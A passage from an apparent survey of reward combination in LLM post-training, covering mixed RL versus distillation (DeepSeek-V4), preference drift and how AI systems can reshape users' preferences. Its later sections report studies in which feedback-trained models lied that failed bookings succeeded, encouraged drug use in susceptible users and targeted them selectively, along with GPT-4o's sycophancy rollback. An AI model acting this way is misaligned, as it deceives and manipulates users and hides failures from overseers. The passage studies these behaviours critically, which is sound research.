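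Lin and colleagues think much of the damage comes from consecutive updates undoing each other. One update might make a token less likely in mathematical answers, and the next might make it more likely again. They measured this by taking each token whose log-probability fell in one update and rose in the next, multiplying the fall by the rise, and averaging over all tokens. For example, a fall of 0.3 followed by a rise of 0.2 contributes 0.06.

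In small controlled tests, this measure had a correlation of 0.40 with the damage to the first domain, with a wide uncertainty range (0.05 to 0.69). The usual approach, which compares the directions in which two domains would push the same model, had a correlation of −0.19, so it was no use for predicting the damage.

Their remedy gives one domain extra weight at each step and discourages raising the probability of tokens that the previous update made less likely. In the larger model, it raised the average across the four domains from 0.430 to 0.482 and coding to 0.453, but instruction following fell slightly. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the remedy averaged 0.374, compared with 0.370 for ordinary GRPO with a small KL penalty. Ordinary mixed GRPO also improved all four domains in that model, so severe interference isn't inevitable.

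### Why reinforcement learning may conflict less

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, seems to cause more conflict between tasks than reinforcement learning does. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic and coding in sequence. Supervised fine-tuning left the model's average score 8.3 points below its starting score, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised it by 10.2 points.

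Their explanation starts from the fact that the advantages in a group add up to zero. Write *S*ₖ for the change in parameters that would make response *k* more likely. For a group of *G* responses, the GRPO update is the average of *A*ₖ*S*ₖ. Because the advantages cancel, subtracting the group's average change *S̄* from every *S*ₖ makes no difference:

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} A_k S_k = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} A_k\,(S_k - \bar{S}).$$

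So whatever the responses have in common drops out, and only the differences between them affect the update. With the usual scaling, the average of *A*ₖ² is 1, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the length of *g* to the root-mean-square length of *S*ₖ − *S̄*. If *V*ᵢ limits this length for task *i*, on average over its prompts, then the overlap between the updates for tasks *i* and *j* satisfies

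$$|\,\mathbb{E}[\,g_i \cdot g_j\,]\,| \le V_i V_j.$$

For supervised fine-tuning, the corresponding limit is *M*ᵢ*M*ⱼ, where *M* is an upper limit on the length of *S* for the example responses. Zhu and colleagues measured typical lengths of about 7.1 for fine-tuning and 0.01 for the differences within a GRPO group. Multiplying two such lengths gives limits of roughly 50 for fine-tuning and 0.0001 for GRPO.

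The theorem shows that the overlap is small in absolute terms, but this is partly because GRPO's updates are small. Two updates of length 0.01 in exactly opposite directions would satisfy the theorem's limit and still cancel completely. The directions of the total parameter changes are better evidence. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.00001 between tasks with reinforcement learning and at least 0.1 with fine-tuning. Adding the specialists' parameter changes together kept about 95% of their performance with reinforcement learning, compared with 66% with fine-tuning.

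But Lin and colleagues found that successive updates can undo each other even when their directions are unrelated at one moment. Mixed training also did slightly worse than separate training in Zhu and colleagues' own experiments. It raised the average by 8.9 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 9.3 for separate specialists, and by 5.6 points in a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 6.5.

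### What might explain the disagreement

The studies that found little interference used only tasks with verifiable rewards. Both studies that found more interference included open conversation, scored by a reward model. Careful step-by-step reasoning helps with mathematics, science and code, whereas a good conversational reply may need to be short or warm. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training on conversation alone lowered the mathematics score from 53.5 to 51.6. Conversation may still not be the main cause of the interference, because no study added it to an otherwise unchanged mixture.

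The starting models also differed. *To Mix or To Merge* used a model already trained on 14 million examples, including conversations and tool use. Reinforcement learning may cause less conflict when the model can already do each task in roughly the right format. The researchers acknowledge that this earlier training could affect how much the domains help one another.

Zhang and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, for one pass through the data. This may have made it harder for the domains to use different parameters, much as small reward models lost more accuracy from pooling. But Zhu and colleagues trained the same kind of added parameters in some experiments and found little conflict, so this can't be the whole explanation.

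Mixed training looks like the better default for a developer whose rewards are all verifiable, because it is cheaper. The case for specialists is stronger when some rewards come from reward models, or when the final model must also judge responses.

### DeepSeek-V4's teachers

DeepSeek-V3.2 went through a stage of mixed reinforcement learning. For its successor, a pair of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, DeepSeek switched to merging and replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

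DeepSeek first fine-tuned a separate copy of the base model on each domain, such as mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following. Each copy then trained with GRPO on that domain's own rewards. This produced more than ten specialists, which became teachers for one final model, the student. As in RM-OPD, the student learned to match its teachers' probabilities for each next token in text that it wrote itself, by minimising

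$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big),$$

where π_θ is the student, π_{Eᵢ} is teacher *i* and *w*ᵢ is that teacher's weight. Training on its own text gives the student corrections for its own mistakes rather than examples of a teacher's work.

Suppose the student gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, while the teacher gives each 50%. The divergence is 0.37. A method that needs less compute, like the one in RM-OPD, uses only the token the student wrote. Its estimate would be 0.59 nine times out of ten and −1.61 otherwise, which is right on average but very noisy. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, so it compared probabilities across the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

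DeepSeek says it switched to distillation because this largely avoids the performance loss that often comes with mixed reinforcement learning or merging weights. It doesn't support this claim with a side-by-side test. The final models perform well, but much else changed from V3.2, so we can't tell from their scores how much the switch helped.

Separate training also let DeepSeek use conflicting rewards. V4 has three modes, from quick answers to very long reasoning, and DeepSeek trained specialists for each with different length penalties. A single reward couldn't both encourage and discourage the same long answer. The student can learn all three modes because the response format, and in one mode an added instruction, shows which mode applies.

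### The policy as its own judge

DeepSeek used rules and tests to score tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it replaced scalar reward models with a generative reward model that follows rubrics. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it both to judge and to write. DeepSeek argues that the judge can therefore use the policy's full reasoning ability and so needs only a small, varied set of human labels.

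Mixed training could be especially harmful in such a system, because the mixed model in *To Mix or To Merge* was very bad at judging its own reasoning. DeepSeek doesn't mention this as a reason for avoiding mixed training, though.

A policy that scores its own responses may also miss its own mistakes. If it has learned a false claim about a drug, it may both write the claim and give it full marks. Using fewer human labels also means that fewer people's judgements shape the reward, and the model's own reasoning determines more of it. That may work well for checking whether an essay answers the question, but it is harder to justify when people disagree about what the answer should be, because the model's reasoning cannot show how many of them would object.

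### Weights on teachers

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, each teacher's weight usually depends on its relative importance, which someone has to decide. To see what the weights do when teachers disagree, suppose two of them apply to the same prompt and their weights sum to one. The student that minimises the loss then gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{E_1}(y)^{w_1}\,\pi_{E_2}(y)^{w_2}.$$

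If a safety teacher refuses a request 90% of the time and a helpfulness teacher refuses it 20% of the time, a student that gives them equal weight will refuse it 60% of the time. Giving the safety teacher 70% of the weight raises that to 75%. Choosing these weights is like Meta's choice of a safety threshold for Llama 2, except that the weights directly affect probabilities rather than a reward.

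In practice, DeepSeek seems to use one teacher per prompt, since it sorts the training samples by teacher. Most mathematics problems clearly belong to the mathematics teacher. But when someone asks for technical details about a pyrotechnic charge, the answer may depend on whether the prompt goes to a teacher trained for science or one trained for safety. The developer then settles the conflict by sorting prompts into domains, though this sorting could easily look like an implementation detail.

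### What distillation can lose

A student can nearly match its teachers on its training tasks and still get worse at others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found this in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. They trained specialists from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three sets of mathematics problems, then distilled them into fresh copies of the same model. Students with one teacher each reached 97% of their teachers' scores on two familiar tests, but did worse than the original model on three harder competition tests.

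| Training | Average loss on the harder tests |
|---|---|
| Specialists | 11.4 points |
| Distillation from one specialist | 8.6 points |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 15.7 points |
| Distillation from several specialists | 11.2 points |
| Distillation from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model | 3.0 points |

Distillation therefore did less damage than the reinforcement learning it replaced, but some damage remained. Some of the loss comes from how the unfamiliar tests were defined. A test counted as unfamiliar if any specialist scored 97% or less of the original model's score on it, so the definition selects tests where specialists had got worse. The last row is better evidence of a problem with distillation itself, because the student still fell behind even though that teacher was generally better than the original model on the harder tests.

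An experiment with a tiny model separates familiar and unfamiliar problems more cleanly. The teacher trained on arithmetic problems that take 11 to 14 steps. The student gained 93% to 96% as much as the teacher had on new problems of that length, but only 76% to 86% as much on problems with 15 to 17 steps.

Students also had trouble combining skills from different teachers. Wang and colleagues paired coding with tool use, mathematics with long documents, and coding with long documents. On tasks that needed both skills, the students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher. In the last pairing, the student improved on all three tests of the separate skills, but was no better than the original model at coding with long documents. Many real requests need several skills at once, so testing each domain separately could overstate how well a merged model will work for users.

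These students trained on narrow datasets, while DeepSeek's V4 had more than ten teachers across many domains, so it may have lost much less. When Wang and colleagues used both a stronger teacher and broader data, the losses on unfamiliar tests disappeared. They also added training that preserves the original model's behaviour, which raised scores on five of eight unfamiliar tests with only a small loss on familiar ones.

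## When people's values change

Every reward described so far has a fixed target, whether one person's wishes, a weighted compromise or a written rubric. A reward model fitted in January reflects what people wanted then, and someone who has since changed careers, found a religion or grown tired of cheerful replies may now want something different. Developers can collect new labels and refit the model, but a chatbot that people talk to every day can also change what they want, and the new labels will then partly reflect its influence.

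### How much preferences drift

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The 404 people they analysed each completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to these six between 6% and 20% of the time, and did so more often when the choice involved many trade-offs.

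Some of this must be indecision, but the researchers also found signs of drift. When they fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions, models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. Personal reward models were also wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least stable participants than for the most stable, and for the least stable group, errors generally became more frequent with time after training.

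One remedy is to give recent labels more weight. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes work showing that reducing the weight of old comparisons exponentially keeps the total loss from drifting preferences within a proven bound, while ordinary DPO gets worse. A KL penalty doesn't solve this problem because it leaves the outdated reward unchanged.

Suppose someone makes one comparison a week, and each comparison loses 10% of its weight every week. After a year they change their mind. Seven weeks later, the new comparisons have 52% of the total weight, compared with 12% if all comparisons counted equally. The drawback is a noisier estimate, which is only about as precise as one from 19 equally weighted comparisons, no matter how long the person has been giving feedback.

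This remedy also assumes that the latest answer is the best one. About half of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the reward should change too, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers can't easily tell from choices alone which explanation is right, so they also need to ask people for their reasons.

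### Which preferences should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, added the person to the usual model of an environment. At each step there is a state *s* of the world and a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. An action *a* can change both, with probabilities

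$$T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a).$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function *R*_θ, so the same action can be good according to one version of the person and bad according to another. To add up rewards over time, the developer has to choose which version's reward function to use at each step.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob's original preferences give being left alone a reward of 10 and seeing conspiracy theories a reward of −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives them a reward of 100 and being left alone a reward of −100. If the system stops, he returns to his original preferences. Here are the totals over three days:

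| Preferences that judge each day | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories daily |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob's on that day | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

Leaving Bob alone is best by his initial preferences, but turning him into a conspiracy theorist is best by his current preferences. His final preferences favour turning him even more strongly, and would favour it even if there were only one day. Giving the reward model Bob's current state of mind as an extra input doesn't avoid the choice of which preferences to use, because it amounts to judging each day by his current preferences. A personal reward that is updated as its user's preferences change has the same problem.

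Carroll and colleagues connect these objectives to existing methods. Recommender systems that count clicks as they happen are close to using current preferences. RLHF resembles using final preferences, because labellers judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. A developer who fits a reward model once and then optimises against it over long conversations is close to using initial preferences.

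Initial preferences can lock people in, even though they seem the safest of the three. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer fits the reward model, the system will keep him one, and pull him back if he starts to lose interest. Refitting won't help, because Bob will say he wants more of the same. Using initial preferences doesn't always stop the system from influencing people either. In another example, Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. The system pushes him into it and keeps him there, because only his original ambition counts.

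Shortening the period over which the system maximises reward sometimes helps. When outcomes are scored by current preferences over only two days, leaving Bob alone scores 20 and influencing him scores 0. But clickbait earns reward immediately and erodes trust later, so a short-sighted system will choose it when a more far-sighted one wouldn't.

The remaining objectives try to separate acceptable influence from unacceptable influence:

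- The developer could judge each step by the preferences the person would have had without the system. This allows for natural change, but the system still pushes Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without it.
- The system could serve current preferences on condition that they develop exactly as they would have without it. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing.
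- The developer could pick one set of preferences as the correct one, such as what Bob would want if he were fully informed. Someone then has to decide what that is.
- The system could act only when every version of the person it could produce would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. The original Bob objects to any exposure, so the system leaves him alone, but it would also have to leave alone many people it could help.

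No formula that uses only the rewards and the ways they change can fix this, as Carroll and colleagues show with another example that has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more, even for times when she is tired. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but not of influencing Bob, but such a formula has to give the same answer in both cases because the numbers are the same.

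### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would learn to exploit this kind of influence. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model even then, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered therapy, bookings, politics and advice on risky decisions.

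The model started out behaving well in almost every case, but learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In the booking task, a tool failed without the user seeing it. The user tended to give a thumbs-down when told about the error, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through. In the therapy task, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

The model also learned which users to target. When only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model gave it to them and behaved well with the rest. Average scores can easily miss this, and scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed.

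The team tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training data improved safety test scores but did little in the therapy task, even when it made up 75% of the mix. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, though, the trained model began talking users out of booking at all instead of lying to them, which was harder to spot.

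These results don't show how often such training would go wrong in practice, because the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and the users weren't real. But a milder version of the problem soon appeared in a product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model for many users, because it was too sycophantic. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), OpenAI blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for weakening the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. This is also a risk of combining rewards, since adding one can undo the protection another provided.

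### What weeks of use do to people

Training on approval is more worrying if the system can change what people approve of. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1 70B every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that it either sought a relationship with the user, through humour, claimed feelings and personal disclosures, or avoided one.

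People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet they were sadder when conversations with these versions ended, and the sadness grew over the month. They didn't find these versions more helpful, and a month of use had no detectable benefit for their psychological or social health.

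A reward model fitted to first impressions would therefore overrate the relationship-seeking style. Refitting on later ratings would correct some of the error, but refitting on how much people want to continue could make it worse, because attachment grew while enjoyment fell. Kirk and colleagues also had a language model grade 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on relationship-seeking, and the scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. This doesn't show that training on approval caused the rise.

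Even a brief conversation with an AI can change people's choices. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to spend five minutes discussing an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a person.

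Before the conversations, about 68% of the first group and 62% of the second had chosen the AI. Most of the gap therefore comes from people becoming more willing to talk to a stranger after talking to one. A 28-day study that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI gives better evidence of a shift towards AI. Daily conversations moved people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) states its main result in its title. Participants in that study talked to an AI every other day for three weeks.

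These experiments show that using a model can change what people want, but none of them then trained a model on the changed preferences. Williams and colleagues show that training can exploit what people reward. We don't yet know how strongly the two effects would reinforce each other.

### A person who is still learning

People's choices can also change while their values stay the same. Someone new to films may try documentaries and comedies before discovering they like thrillers most. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, usually assumes that the person already knows what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer from the choices of someone who is still learning this. The observer sees what the person picks, but not how much they enjoy it.

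The answer depends on how the person learns. Suppose first that they are a "no-regret" learner, meaning that their average loss from not always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then assume that the person's most recent choice is their favourite. If the person's total loss over *T* choices is at most *f*(*T*), the observer's is at most 1 + *f*(*T*). But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person values each option. For example, someone who ends up watching only thrillers might like comedies nearly as much, or hate them.

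A less consistent person reveals more, because they never stop choosing the options they like less, and the observer can learn from how often they choose each one. Suppose they choose each option with probability proportional to exp(β*R̂*), where *R̂* is their current estimate of its reward and approaches the true reward over time. If they pick thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, and β is 1, thrillers have a reward 0.69 higher than comedies and 1.79 higher than documentaries. The person's early mistakes count for less as choices accumulate.

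Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this method recovers the rewards under their assumptions, including a known β and a fixed total for the rewards. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that an observer could also reliably match this person's choice probabilities.

These results hold only if the true reward is fixed and the observer doesn't interfere. A film service that recommends mostly thrillers breaks the second condition. If its user ends up watching only thrillers, they may have discovered that they like them, come to like them because of the service, or been offered little else.

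### Refitting on the policy's own responses

Repeated rounds of RLHF can go wrong even if people's preferences never change. Developers often alternate between training the policy and refitting the reward model on labels for the policy's latest responses. This should correct the reward model's errors as the policy finds them. But it also means the policy affects which data the reward model learns from, and ordinary training doesn't account for this.

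Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, worked out what it leaves out. A policy that took account of the next refit would maximise

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + g \cdot I(x,y).$$

Here *I*(*x*,*y*) is how the reward model's parameters would change if this response counted slightly more in its training data, and *g* is the direction of change that would most increase the policy's average reward. Without the second term, training pushes the policy toward responses that the current reward model overrates. The reward model is then retrained mainly on those responses, which can reinforce its errors instead of correcting them. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse. In their tests with small networks, it was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

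Their correction, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), puts the missing term back. The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large model, so they approximate it with a penalty. If *U* is a response's true value, its score becomes

$$r - \gamma\,(r - U)\,\lVert \nabla r \rVert^2,$$

where γ sets the strength of the correction and the last factor measures how easily training on the response would change its score. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the last factor is 1. A response that scores 5 but is really worth 2 drops to 3.5, so it now loses to one that scores 4 and is worth 4.

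In practice nobody knows *U*, so Gauthier and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the error from how the reward model's judgements changed at its last refit. If the refit lowered a response's lead over an alternative, this version reduces the response's score, on the assumption that the lead is still too large.

The experiments tested both versions on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with a second language model in place of human labellers. A third model compared answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Leaving out ties, the version that used the true preferences beat ordinary iterative RLHF in 63.2% of comparisons. The practical version won 54.6%, with nearly half of all comparisons tied. This is encouraging but weak evidence for a method meant for much larger models.

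FPO also offers no protection when the policy can change people's minds. *U* then changes with the reward, so a response that people have come to like under the system's influence isn't overrated and gets no penalty. Looking further ahead could make this worse, because a policy that anticipates future labels could gain by making people easier to please.

### Fixed and revisable values

Some philosophers would say that the mistake is to aim at a fixed target at all. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed specification of values, whether a reward function, a constitution or a set of learned preferences, can keep AI systems aligned as they become more capable and autonomous. The argument has three premises:

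- Facts about what people choose don't determine what they ought to choose, as David Hume argued. The same label might express a deep conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding.
- Values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, as Isaiah Berlin argued. Putting them on one scale therefore hides conflicts that have no correct solution.
- AI systems change the world in which people wrote the specification, and with it the meaning of the words. An assistant may have to get its users' consent before acting. If it has spent months winning their trust, they may agree to things they would once have refused, and the rule doesn't say whether that still counts as consent.

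Spizzirri adds that the usual workarounds for each problem undermine one another. For example, keeping several objectives separate avoids putting them on a single scale, but their meanings change as people use the system. The problems begin when the people and events a specification governs can no longer change it.

The first two premises count just as much against a specification that developers revise every week, because each revision still relies on what people say and choose, and the system still has to trade one value against another whenever it acts. Only the third premise gives a reason to prefer revision. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often good enough for limited tools that people monitor, and leaves open whether the alternative can work.

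There is also a case for keeping some rules fixed, because a specification that follows people's latest views can't protect them from a system that changes those views. Users who have come to trust the assistant too much would probably also approve a new rule that gave it more freedom. The original Bob's objection to conspiracy theories protects him only if the later Bob can't overrule it. But if the developer wrote the rule down only after Bob's views had changed, a fixed rule would keep favouring his new beliefs even if he came to doubt them.

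One compromise is to update the reward as people's values change, but to treat changes the system caused with more suspicion. This requires an estimate of how people would have changed without the system. A developer could estimate this with a comparison group, as in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, where a second group of 1,506 people had only one conversation with the AI during the month. The developer could then freely refit the reward model to changes that appear in both groups, and ask people to review those that appear only among heavy users.

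Such a comparison measures average effects, so it could miss a system that manipulates 2% of its users. It will also get harder to run as fewer people go a month without talking to a chatbot. And it can't show whether a change was for the worse, since a good teacher also changes what people want.
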